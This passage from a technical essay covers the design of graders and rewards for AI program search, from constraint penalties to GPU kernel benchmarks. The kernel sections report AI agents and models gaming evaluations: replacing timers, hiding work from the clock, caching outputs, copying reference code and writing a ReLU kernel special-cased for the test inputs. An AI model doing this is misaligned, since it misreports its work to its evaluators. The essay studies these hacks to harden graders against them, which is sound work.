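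A penalty with this property is called exact. Janesch and Santos, in *Exact Penalty Methods with Constrained Subproblems*, credit Luenberger with showing in 1970 that the largest shadow price is the threshold for convex problems. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, proved under weaker conditions that a single weight above this threshold is enough, which removes the need to try a series of increasing weights.

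The designer of a grader rarely knows the shadow prices, but can often bound them. Take any solution x that satisfies every constraint with at least s to spare. The inequality above then gives

Σ λᵢ ≤ (V(0) − f(x)) / s.

An empty van earns nothing and leaves 8 cubic metres and 8 tonnes unused. No load can earn more than 400 euros, which is what 8 cubic metres of sand would earn if there were no weight limit. The shadow prices therefore add up to at most 400/8 = 50, and any penalty weight above 50 is safe. Mangasarian compares this bound with Zangwill's older threshold, which is slightly higher because it adds 1 to the numerator.

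Without such a calculation, a fixed weight is a guess. The penalty rule in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) scales the constraints to a common size, then adds 2.5 times the total violation to the objective being minimised. On a convex problem, this works only if no shadow price exceeds 2.5 in the scaled units.

Squaring the violations, another common choice, removes the guarantee. A small violation v improves the objective by about λv but adds a penalty of only wv², so breaking the constraint slightly always improves the score, and the score is best when the violation is λ/(2w). With a weight of 1,000, the trader would still overload the van by 10 kg.

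In nonconvex problems, a search can also get stuck at an infeasible point. Janesch and Santos discuss the constraint x³ − x + 1 = 0, whose only solution is near −1.32, but the violation has a local minimum near 0.58. A search that starts there and accepts only small improvements will never leave, however large the weight is.

### Dropping a customer to save 30 km

Shadow prices don't help decide whether to visit a customer, because the requirement to visit can't be relaxed by a small amount. Leaving out D saves 30 km and adds a penalty of 20 km, so the plan without D scores 38 and beats the best valid plan by 10. An evolutionary search with this grader would breed new programs from ones that skip remote customers. If the penalty were only 4 km per skipped customer, the best-scoring plan would be to stay at the depot, with a score of 16.

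A penalty of 31 would fix this instance, but the next one may have a customer 40 km away, whom a program can drop to save 80 km. If each order fits in the van, a safe penalty for each missing customer is anything above twice the distance to the farthest customer. Adding a separate return trip for each missing customer makes the plan valid, and each trip is shorter than the penalty it removes, so the completed plan always scores better than the incomplete one. This argument fails if the driver's working day is limited, because there may be no time for the extra trips.

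Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance for AlphaEvolve users, lists this risk as "constraint penalty ignoring". It recommends increasing the penalty weight substantially. If the behaviour continues, it recommends adding a sentence to the problem description saying that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

Raising the penalty weight works once the weight exceeds the largest gain from any violation, but in most non-convex problems the user doesn't know that gain. A trial run without violations is weak evidence that the weight is high enough, because a later program may find a violation that gains more. The added sentence may change what the language model proposes, but it doesn't change how programs are scored, so a program that breaks the rule and scores well still becomes a parent.

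A gate implements the same rule in the grader's code and needs no calibration. It suits the delivery round better, because feasible plans are easy to find there and the verifier can detect every violation. A penalty is worth calibrating carefully when feasible solutions are so rare that the search needs guidance to reach one.

Scaling the objective can make a penalty as safe as a gate. In another Erdős problem, the task is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to N as possible so that every pair meets a certain condition. Georgiev and colleagues scored each set by dividing its size by N and subtracting the number of pairs that broke the condition. The first term is at most 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score. Invalid sets are still ranked, from those with few bad pairs to those with many.

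### Feasibility first, objective second

Deb (1998) shows in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* that heavy penalties can cause trouble too. Deb used a genetic algorithm to design a welded beam at the lowest cost by choosing four dimensions under five constraints. The algorithm breeds lists of numbers much as AlphaEvolve breeds programs, and Deb ran it 50 times for each penalty weight.

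With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs found no feasible design in 40,080 evaluations, although three runs came within 10% of the best known cost. With larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but most of these cost over 50% more than the best known. Deb attributes this to the first feasible design having such an advantage that its copies took over the population before anything better appeared.

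Coello Coello describes the ideal penalty as just high enough to stop infeasible solutions from winning. A light penalty makes the search waste time among infeasible solutions, while a heavy one can trap it in the first feasible region it reaches if there are several separate regions.

Deb avoided the choice of a weight by comparing solutions in pairs, with three rules that go back to a suggestion by Goldberg. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one, the better objective value decides between two feasible solutions, and the smaller total violation decides between two infeasible ones. For a minimisation problem, this formula gives the same ranking:

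score = f(x) if x is feasible, and f_max + Σ vᵢ otherwise.

Here f_max is the objective value of the worst feasible solution in the current population. In the table it is 54, so the plan without D scores 55 and the empty plan 58. The designer doesn't have to decide how many kilometres a missing customer is worth. If a plan can also overload the van, the designer still has to decide how many excess crates are as bad as a missing customer, but a poor choice can't make an infeasible plan rank above a feasible one.

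With these rules and a revised algorithm, all 50 runs came within 0.1% of the best known cost. The rules account for only part of this result, because the revised algorithm also stored the dimensions as real numbers instead of binary digits, used methods to keep its population diverse and ran for longer. When Deb combined the rules with the old binary encoding, no run came within 50% of the best known cost, which is a worse result than he got using the penalty with a weight of 1. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* names loss of diversity as the main weakness of putting feasibility first.

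A softer version in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* compares two solutions by objective value whenever both total violations are at most ε. This preserves good solutions that are slightly infeasible, but the search will treat ε as a tolerance and violate the constraints by up to that amount. A grader can avoid accepting these infeasible solutions by lowering ε to zero before the search ends.

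### Repair before scoring

The grader can score f(R(x)) instead of f(x), where R is a procedure that turns any candidate solution x into a feasible one. The repair in the table adds a separate trip for every missing customer. Leaving out D then gains nothing, because the added trip restores the 30 km.

Coello Coello reports that Richardson and colleagues found a penalty should be close to the expected cost of repairing a solution to make it feasible, and should seldom be lower. By this guideline, the penalty of 20 for dropping D was 10 km too low. Richardson and colleagues also found that penalties based on the distance from feasibility work better than penalties that only count broken constraints.

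*Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) describes a comparison in which a simple repair did far better than a penalty alone. The problem was set covering, where the aim is to choose the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item. One repair for such problems adds sets until every item is covered, then removes redundant sets, starting with the most expensive.

The drawback is that the grader does part of the program's work. A program that returns no trips gets 54 km after repair, only 12.5% more than the best plan. This is harmless if the aim is to find a good plan, but in a benchmark a model would get nearly full marks for an empty list. *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization* (2015) notes from earlier studies that repair can also narrow the search. The repair for the delivery round gives every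 missing customer a separate trip, so it can never combine B and C into one trip, even though they fit.

### Whether skipping hard instances pays

A program usually runs on many instances, and the grader has to combine those scores as well. *HeuriGym* uses the Quality-Yield Index. Yield, Y, is the share of instances for which the program's solution passes the verifier. Quality, Q, is an average over those instances only. Each one contributes c*/c, where c is the cost of the program's solution and c* the cost of an expert's, with a maximum of 1. The index is the harmonic mean of the two:

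QYI = 2QY / (Q + Y).

A program that solves 80 of 100 instances with an average quality of 0.9 has an index of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.847. Suppose it also solves the other 20, with an average quality of q. Yield rises to 1, average quality becomes 0.72 + 0.2q, and the index exceeds 0.847 if q is above about 0.07. In a minimisation problem, a solution of that quality has an objective value around 14 times the expert's, so submitting almost any valid answer raises the index.

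Averaging quality over only the solved instances would reward a program for skipping instances. The program would score 0.9 without the 20 extra answers, and adding them would lower its score unless their average quality was at least 0.9. The surest way to score high would be to answer only the easiest instance.

The Quality-Yield Index rewards skipping only when the answer would be very poor. If there are many instances, one more answer raises the index when its quality exceeds

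Q(1 − Q/Y).

This threshold peaks at Y/4, when Q is half of Y, so it never exceeds 0.25. A program that solves 90 of 100 instances with an average quality of 0.5 scores 0.643. If it also submits valid answers of quality 0.1 for the other ten, its score falls to 0.630. The loss is small, but a program would rank higher by not submitting answers that look bad.

Multiplying Q by Y removes even this incentive. The product is the average over all instances, with failures counted as zero, so every valid answer adds to it. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of average, without HeuriGym's cap, in a benchmark of ten NP-hard tasks.

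The cap at 1 also limits the effect of gaps in the verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts a solution with an absurdly low objective value, that instance still contributes only 1. Without the cap, it could outweigh all the others. The drawback is that a program gets no credit for beating the expert.

### Partial credit for failures

Training needs a score even for programs that produce nothing valid, and a single failure score would hide how far each of them got. In ThetaEvolve, where the language model edits an existing program, Wang and colleagues assign scores in stages:

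| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The response contains no edit in the required format | −0.4 |
| The edit leaves the program unchanged | −0.3 |
| The program crashes, runs out of time or returns no solution | −0.2 |
| The solution fails the validity check | −0.1 |
| The solution is valid | its objective score |

Valid solutions never score below zero on these tasks, so this scheme ranks every failure below every valid solution and also ranks the failures among themselves. Near a record, most edits make a program worse, so a model could protect its reward by returning the best program again. Wang and colleagues therefore also penalise a new program if it matches any program in the database when comments are ignored.

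The stages are coarse, so a packing with one tiny overlap gets the same −0.1 as a packing with all 26 circles in the same place. A program that returns a placeholder also scores higher than one that times out during a serious attempt. This matters little once valid solutions are common, but early on it could encourage correctly formatted but useless answers.

Valid scores can also be too close together to be useful. On one ThetaEvolve task, they range from about 0.90 to 0.96. For such tasks, the system can rescale a hand-chosen range of scores to run from 0 to 3, and can make the scale nonlinear so that improvements near the record count for more.

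NP-Engine's reward puts more weight on feasibility. The language model writes the answer directly instead of writing a program. It receives 1 for the correct format and −1 for a wrong one. An invalid answer subtracts 1.5 from this score, while a valid answer adds up to 1, depending on how it compares with a heuristic solver's result. A correctly formatted answer therefore scores between 1 and 2 if it is valid and −0.5 if it is not.

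These numbers favour caution. Suppose the model can give a safe answer of quality 0.5, which earns 1.5, or attempt an answer of quality 1 that is valid with probability p. The attempt earns on average

2p − 0.5(1 − p) = 2.5p − 0.5,

which exceeds 1.5 only if p is above 0.8. If the reward were simply the quality, with zero for invalid answers, the attempt would pay as soon as p was above 0.5.

The results fit this incentive. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its share of feasible answers from 29.6% to 93.1% and its average quality, with failures counted as zero, from 14.6% to 46.6%. The average quality of the feasible answers alone was roughly 50% both before and after training, so nearly all of the gain came from feasibility. Li and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of the 1.5 penalty from that of the rest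 of the training.

### Guiding a search with a softer score

The best argument for soft scores comes from problems in which a strict score is the same almost everywhere. In the problem of the seven touching cylinders, which all have radius 1, two cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. The obvious strict score counts the touching pairs and gives −∞ for overlaps. Nearly every arrangement has no pair at exactly that distance, so almost all arrangements without overlaps would score zero, and a search could not use the score to identify those close to a solution.

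Georgiev and colleagues instead minimised the sum of (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between two axes. The sum falls smoothly as the cylinders approach contact and reaches zero only when every pair touches. AlphaEvolve reduced it to about 10⁻²³ within two hours. For eight cylinders, the sum never fell below 0.003, which suggests that no such arrangement exists. Georgiev and colleagues report that the continuous score made the search faster and more successful, but they give no figures for a search that used the count.

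They combined the two approaches for the Olympiad problem about covering a grid with tiles. Overlapping tiles received an infinite penalty. Otherwise the score was the number of tiles plus, for each row and column, the difference between its number of uncovered squares and the required number. Removing a tile from a valid arrangement makes the score worse, because it lowers the tile count by 1 but adds at least 2 to the penalty. Each newly uncovered square counts once in its row and once in its column.

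A soft score can also lead to a near miss that nobody can turn into a solution. In the "happy ending" problem, the task was to place 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points in the plane without any k of them forming a convex polygon, and the score counted these polygons. For every k tried, up to 8, AlphaEvolve got the count down to one and no further. Mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible for k = 4, 5 and 6. This score would rank these arrangements just short of success, although they are worthless as solutions.

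The grader can keep the benefits of a soft score by using it only to choose parents and accepting results only after a strict check. It stores the soft score and the strict verdict for each program, and keeps a separate record of the best solution that passed. Without that record, infeasible solutions with better soft scores may push a valid one out of the database. The soft score still needs a large enough penalty, because if dropping D gives a better score, the search may never produce a valid plan.

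The strict check should also include held-out instances, as Google Cloud recommends. Bérczi inspected programs with AlphaEvolve's built-in visualisations, which helped reveal when a perfect score came from a weak test suite or a scoring defect.

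## When the score is the program's own running time

In the problems so far, the grader scored the program's answer, and running time was only a limit. When the task is to make existing code faster, running time becomes the objective and correctness becomes the constraint. A grader can check a delivery route completely, but it can't test a program on every possible input, so it runs the program on sample inputs and compares the outputs with those of a trusted reference, within a tolerance. It also can't recompute the running time from the output, so it has to run the model's code and time it, often with the clock in the same process as the code.

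Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. In each task, the language model is given a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and has to write a faster kernel. The speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's, so a value below 1 means the kernel is slower.

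### What NVIDIA's grader rejected

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, present a similar benchmark of 235 tasks from NVIDIA. To get strong baselines, they had AI agents speed up the reference programs over several rounds, in which each new group of agents could build on the valid solutions of the last. The grader rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation:

| Weak point | What the submission did | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
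|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | Calculated with fewer digits, then converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interference with the timer | Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work outside the timed window | Ran the calculation in a queue that the timer did not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached outputs | Stored correct results and returned them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
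| Other | Used other ways to hide work, or stopped calculating after passing the check | 29 | 0.7% |

The timer can miss work done on a graphics processor, because the main processor sends it jobs and carries on without waiting for them to finish. If the timer stops before every job has finished, it may record little more than the time taken to send them. Some submissions returned an object that did its calculation only when the verifier read it, after the timer had stopped.

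A single run is too noisy to trust, so SOL-ExecBench times 50 runs in each of three trials. If every run has the same input, a program can do the calculation once, cache the result and reuse it in later runs. Sometimes a program can skip the calculation entirely. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a kernel could read them.

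The 14.5% is the share that the grader flagged, using runtime checks and a language model that read the code. This figure may include some legitimate kernels, and it leaves out any tricks the grader missed. A missed trick could spread because later agents start from earlier solutions, so people review each solution before it becomes a baseline.

### Leaving the work to the reference

A program can also avoid the task by calling the code it should replace. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a model trained to write kernels on 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed-up, and an incorrect one scored 0. A copy of the PyTorch reference has a speed-up of about 1, so it would score about 1.3, while a kernel that does the work itself at half the reference's speed would score only 0.8.

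In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference or reused its code indirectly. A larger model took a subtler shortcut, rewriting the simple operations in a chain and leaving the expensive one to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any response that contained PyTorch's functional operators. The rule also excludes kernels that sensibly leave one step to a well-tuned library, but it makes the score measure the model's own code.

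On 100 other tasks, the final model produced a correct kernel for 82%, up from 56% before training. Its average speed-up rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting failures as zero and using the best of 16 attempts at each task. Each attempt had eight rounds of revision.

### Answers that fit only the test inputs

KernelBench's standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the prompt shows the model how the grader generates them. One task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Because the test inputs include no negative numbers, a program can pass by returning its input unchanged.

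*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written such a kernel. It returned the input unchanged if the dimensions matched those of the test, and ran a correct ReLU otherwise. The recorded speed-up was 374. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, and the code supports that reading. An input's dimensions don't determine the sign of its numbers, so the condition makes sense only if the author knew the test.

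Their averages are geometric means, the nth root of the product of n speed-ups. This dampens extreme values, but one false speed-up of 374 among 100 tasks still makes the average about 6% higher than if that kernel had only matched PyTorch's speed.

Narrow test inputs also hide honest mistakes. Many kernels compute the variance of a list of numbers, and the quickest formula is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the two terms are about 100,020,001.67 and 100,020,001, so the variance is about 0.67. The usual 32-bit format can store only multiples of 8 at that size, so the computed difference can be 0 or 8 but not 0.67. A GPT-5.5 kernel that used this formula was accurate to within 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but its largest error was 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs.

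Random test inputs can fail to expose a shortcut even if they vary widely. Suppose a program must decide whether the row numbers in a list are consecutive, but checks only the first, middle and last entries. It will wrongly accept 10, 11, 12, 17, 14. A test made of consecutive lists and random lists would almost never include such a case.

KernelBench varied the numbers in its test inputs but kept their dimensions and memory layout fixed. To audit the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier system, the AI CUDA Engineer, and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. This figure comes from one system's kernels, so it may not apply to other models.

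Changing only the input dimensions would not have caught the ReLU kernel, because it calculates correctly at every size except the original. A grader needs to test new input values at the original size as well as new sizes.

### How many speed-ups survive

KernelBench-Verified, from researchers at Meta and Stanford, keeps the input's dimensions fixed and tests each kernel on four sets of values: the originals, and the originals multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by -1. A kernel must pass on all four. Multiplying by -1 exposed the most failures.

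The second change in KernelBench-Verified makes the PyTorch baseline faster by letting it use the fastest circuits on modern NVIDIA chips. By default, PyTorch doesn't use them to multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers. One line of code switches them on, but the inputs are then rounded to about three significant digits. Without this change, a kernel that used these circuits could look much faster than PyTorch, even though any user could get the same speedup by adding that line.

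Under the old rules, GPT-5.5's average speed-up was 1.43. With both changes it fell to 0.88, so its correct kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Each of the seven models, tested in May 2026, had five attempts per task without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted:

| Model | Single operations | Chains | Full networks | All tasks | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks with a kernel faster than PyTorch |
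|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
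| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The faster baseline lowered scores more than the hidden inputs did. On chains of operations, it cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easiest, the hidden inputs cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then cut it to 0.90. A task counted as sensitive to the baseline if at least one model lost half its speed-up under the new baseline, and as sensitive to the hidden inputs if at least one model had a kernel that passed the old test but failed a new one. Of all 250 tasks, 21.2% were sensitive only to the baseline, 11.6% only to the hidden inputs and 2.4% to both.

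These results don't show that the models couldn't speed up code. Even GPT-5.5's 0.88 includes faster kernels for 53% of the tasks. In a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations. Its kernels combined several steps and so moved less data to and from memory. PyTorch can also combine steps automatically, but Zhang and colleagues left that feature off, and they expect that turning it on would make the baseline harder to beat.

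Three tasks were flawed and had to be removed, because their correct output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that simply returned zeros, with speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Hidden inputs could not expose these kernels, since their output was always correct. They would have raised the average speed-up across the 100 chains of operations by about 14%, compared with kernels that only matched PyTorch's speed.

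After both changes, 453 kernels from five of the models were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models read each kernel's code and agreed that six were hacks. Zhang and colleagues cleared two of the six and judged the other four, or 0.9% of the 453, to be hacks.

Some of those four are debatable. One kernel multiplies the numbers in a row one after another and stops once the product is so small that it is stored as zero. Every later product must then be zero too, unless the row contains an infinity or NaN, so the shortcut is correct for ordinary numbers, although its speed depends on the test inputs. Another of the four was plainly wrong, because it matched a billion predictions with the wrong labels. It passed because the test compared only the average error, in which individual errors can cancel out, and randomly assigned labels gave almost the same average.

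### When fewer digits are a fair optimisation

Reduced precision was the most common reason for rejection in SOL-ExecBench, yet KernelBench-Verified's faster baseline depends on it. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy negligible for neural networks. Lin and colleagues also allow lower precision in some cases, if the input and output formats match and the result stays within tight tolerances. Whether reduced precision counts as cheating therefore depends on how much loss of accuracy the user accepts.

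Half-precision (16-bit) numbers keep about three significant digits. Rounding a number of ordinary size to this format changes it by at most 0.05%, and by about 0.017% on average. KernelBench-Verified accepts errors of up to 0.1% plus a fixed allowance of 0.001, so an exact result rounded once to half precision would pass. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, requires the average relative error on 32-bit tasks to stay below 0.012%, so the same result would fail. Both verdicts are reasonable because the two benchmarks require different levels of accuracy.

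A tolerance can be too tight for any fast kernel to meet. Graphics processors add long lists in parallel, and changing the order of addition slightly changes the rounding error. For a million numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate an error of about 10⁻⁴, rising to as much as 6 × 10⁻⁴ after several such steps, so they set the tolerance at 10⁻³. When they tightened it to 10⁻⁴, the share of single operations that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because it covers only kernels that pass the check, and the kernels wrongly rejected by the stricter check were mainly slow ones that add long lists.

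CANN Bench has a second test for results near zero, where a harmless rounding error can be large relative to the result. The kernel passes if it has at most twice as many errors there as a trusted program running in the same number format. This separates errors that the format makes unavoidable from those that the kernel adds. Individual tasks can have looser limits, which the grader records with the result so that readers can tell a relaxed pass from a strict one.

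Sometimes the right tolerance depends on where the kernel is used. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that passed all its unit tests, which check one piece of code in isolation. It added numbers in a varying order and rounded some partial sums differently from the original. Inside a language model, these tiny differences built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps, and the model did worse on a set of school maths problems. The same kernel might have been accurate enough for a model with fewer layers or shorter answers.

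The task description should state the permitted error and the conditions under which it applies. Using lower precision is a legitimate optimisation if the kernel's output stays within that error. If the user wants 32-bit arithmetic throughout, the description has to include that requirement, because comparing outputs cannot fully enforce a rule about the method.

### When a kernel may rely on the size of its input

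Many fast kernels work only for inputs of certain dimensions. In one KernelBench task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels, the number in the test. The compiler could then write out all 64 steps in advance and keep intermediate results in the fastest memory. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but given more than 64 channels, it would skip the extra ones without raising an error.

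Both language-model judges called fixing the kernel's channel count a hack. Zhang and colleagues overruled them because programmers routinely write kernels for fixed dimensions and the task specified 64 channels. Gao and colleagues want kernels that work for many sizes, so each CANN Bench task has 20 public and 80 hidden test cases with varying dimensions. In at least half of the public cases, the size is awkward for the chip's memory system.

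Each rule is reasonable for some users. A company that runs one model with fixed dimensions loses nothing if the kernel works only for those dimensions, while a general-purpose library needs a kernel that handles many. The task should state the range of dimensions the kernel must support, and the kernel should report an error or switch to slower general code when it receives an input outside that range.

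The ReLU kernel also switched to general code for other sizes, so switching alone doesn't identify a hack. The distinction depends on whether the fast version is correct for every permitted set of numbers at the size it was written for. The 64-channel loop is, but the ReLU shortcut fails if any number is negative.

### Protecting the clock

SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in a separate process so that one submission can't alter the grader's state for later ones. A submission can still reach the timing functions inside its own process, so the grader checks before and after the run that they haven't been changed. It also checks for extra threads, waits for hidden work to finish, and accepts only ordinary, fully calculated outputs.

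The grader bans programs from using several queues at once, because hidden work is hard to detect when they do. The ban also rejects some valid programs that use several queues to run independent steps in parallel. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large kernels in their benchmark usually gain little from the technique.

To guard against caching, the grader copies the input to a new memory address before every timed run and clears 256 megabytes of fast memory. It also checks correctness on several sets of random numbers. The new address stops a program from recognising an input by its location, but the program can still recognise the contents. Changing the numbers between timed runs prevents this, and checking the output of those runs catches a program that stops calculating once it has passed the first test. CANN Bench offers a second check on fresh inputs, but it is off by default.

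Hidden tests work best if the model can't predict them. The four versions in KernelBench-Verified are public, so a future model could write a kernel that handles only those. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and their dimensions from the prompt and had the models try again, none of the hacks they had identified remained exploitable. But the models need the dimensions for legitimate optimisation too. A prompt could instead give the dimensions and the full range of permitted values, and keep the actual test values secret.

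### A speed limit for the hardware

Physics provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's code. A chip can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second, so a kernel needs at least

T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

The ReLU test has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, or about 1.6 billion, at 4 bytes each. A kernel that reads them all and writes a new result moves about 12.9 billion bytes. The H200 chip in that test can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A correct kernel could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second. A grader that checked running times against this minimum could have flagged the result without looking at the code or testing a negative input.

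Both SOL-ExecBench and CANN Bench treat a time below the limit as a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating, because the limit may be miscalculated or the kernel may legitimately skip work. Lin and colleagues derive their limits from the inputs' dimensions, so a kernel that exploits repeated numbers could legitimately beat them. The check also misses any fake speed-up whose reported time stays above the limit.

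The two benchmarks also build the limit into the score. With T for the kernel's time and T_base for the baseline's, the score is

(T_base − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min)).

The score is 0.5 if the kernel matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. Gao and colleagues do not cap it at 1. It can be undefined or negative for times faster than the limit, although they state that it remains well defined. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 80, a reported time of 20 makes the denominator zero, and a time of 10 gives a score of −3. The grader should therefore investigate impossible times before calculating a score, especially if a search would use that score to choose parents.

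### Timing the whole application

RealisticTritonBench runs its timer outside the program being graded. Its 31 tasks come from real changes to PyTorch and to two systems that run language models, vLLM and SGLang. The grader puts the new kernel into the complete system, and a separate program measures the time between sending a request and receiving the response. Work that the kernel hides in another queue either delays the response or produces a wrong one. Stale cached outputs should also cause errors, because thousands of later calculations depend on them. Huang and colleagues argue that this design would defeat the usual tricks, but they do not report testing it with kernels written to cheat.

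On average, the five language models tested passed all the unit tests on 43.23% of the tasks, but succeeded on only 18.71%. To succeed, a kernel also had to preserve the accuracy of the whole system and come within about 2% of the speed of the version that human experts had approved. Part of the gap therefore comes from correct kernels that were too slow. Accuracy also held up in only 47.65% of the cases that passed the unit tests. The rule allowed no drop in accuracy, so it may have failed some harmless kernels, because tiny rounding differences can change a few answers for better or worse.

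Timing the whole application makes small improvements hard to see. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the response time, making it twice as fast shortens the response by 1%. Huang and colleagues measured about 1% variation between repeated runs, so ranking such kernels still requires timing them separately.

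## What error messages make a model optimise during search

After checking a route or timing a kernel, the grader sends the model a result, which can be a single word, a number or several pages of detail. The score determines which programs are kept, but the text also affects which programs the model writes next, so the grader's designer has to choose how much to explain.

### One failed route at six levels of detail

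Suppose a model's program for the delivery round goes through the customers in the order A, B, C. If the van is carrying fewer than 8 crates, the program adds the next customer's order. Otherwise it ends the trip and skips that customer. The program loads 4 crates for A and 5 for B, which makes 9, so it ends the trip and skips C. The result is one 12 km trip that overloads the van by one crate.

| Level of feedback | What the model receives | What it would probably change |
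|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Infeasible" | Anything, perhaps the whole algorithm |
| Score | 42 (lower is better) | Any part of the program, to see whether the score falls |
| Violated constraints | Van overloaded, customer missing | The loading code and the code that covers the customers |
| Size and place | The trip to A and B carries 9 crates, but the limit is 8. C gets no delivery. | The loading test and the treatment of C |
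| Full trace | All of the above, plus the load at each step and the point where the trip ended | The two faulty lines |
| The grader's source code | The exact tests a plan must pass | The two faulty lines, or whatever else would satisfy the tests |

The score of 42 is the 12 km plus penalties of 10 for the extra crate and 20 for the missing customer. A model given only the total can't recover these parts.

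The trace shows that both violations come from the same few lines. The program should include the new order when it tests the load, and if the order doesn't fit, it should start a new trip with that customer. With these two repairs, it sends the van to A alone, then to B and C, which is the best plan, with a total distance of 18 km.

The source code can also show what the verifier doesn't check. If the verifier only counts stops, for example, a model that has seen the code could list A twice and never deliver to B.

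### More rounds and more instances

*HeuriGym*'s researchers varied the number of feedback rounds and demonstration instances for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pickup and delivery with time windows. The Quality-Yield Index, which combines the share of feasible solutions with their quality, changed as follows:

| Demonstration instances | Feedback rounds | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 |
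| 5 | 10 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.235 |

More rounds also give the model more attempts, but extra attempts alone don't explain the gain in the index, because ten rounds without demonstration instances did no better than one round with five instances. The instances both trigger error messages and show the model what real data look like, and the ablation doesn't separate these two effects. It also covers only one model and one problem.

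Across all nine *HeuriGym* problems, most of the gain in feasibility came in the first five rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 9.2% of the instances after one round, 58.7% after five and 60.1% after ten. This measure can't fall, because it counts an instance as solved once any program has solved it.

On the same benchmark, three open-source evolutionary systems, HSEvo, ReEvo and EoH, each used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce hundreds of programs and reached an index of about 0.45. The same model reached 0.62 in ten rounds of HeuriGym's plain feedback loop. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the three systems' lack of execution errors and verification results. But these systems also lose context between iterations and were designed for programs of under 20 lines, whereas HeuriGym's problems typically need more than 300. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap better error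 messages would close.

### Feedback that stays with the program

CheckMate, which tests answers against a formal specification, writes a report (an "artifact" in OpenEvolve) for each failed instance. Semmelrock and colleagues distinguish five kinds of failure: the program crashes, gives up deliberately, exceeds its time or memory, returns malformed output, or returns an answer that violates the specification. The artifact contains the instance, the kind of failure and a suggested repair in plain language. It can also include the error message, the position of a syntax error or the list of violated constraints. CheckMate stores the artifact with the program and adds it to the prompt whenever that program becomes a parent, even many rounds later.

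A program that never produces an answer gives the verifier nothing to diagnose. The researchers therefore designed a Failure Protocol, which instructs the model to write programs that stop with an explanation when failure looks likely. The program reports that the instance appears to have no solution, that the search method won't find the solution, or that the program can't undo an earlier wrong decision. It can also add details such as where it got stuck. CheckMate then adds that the program must be at fault, because every training instance has a solution.

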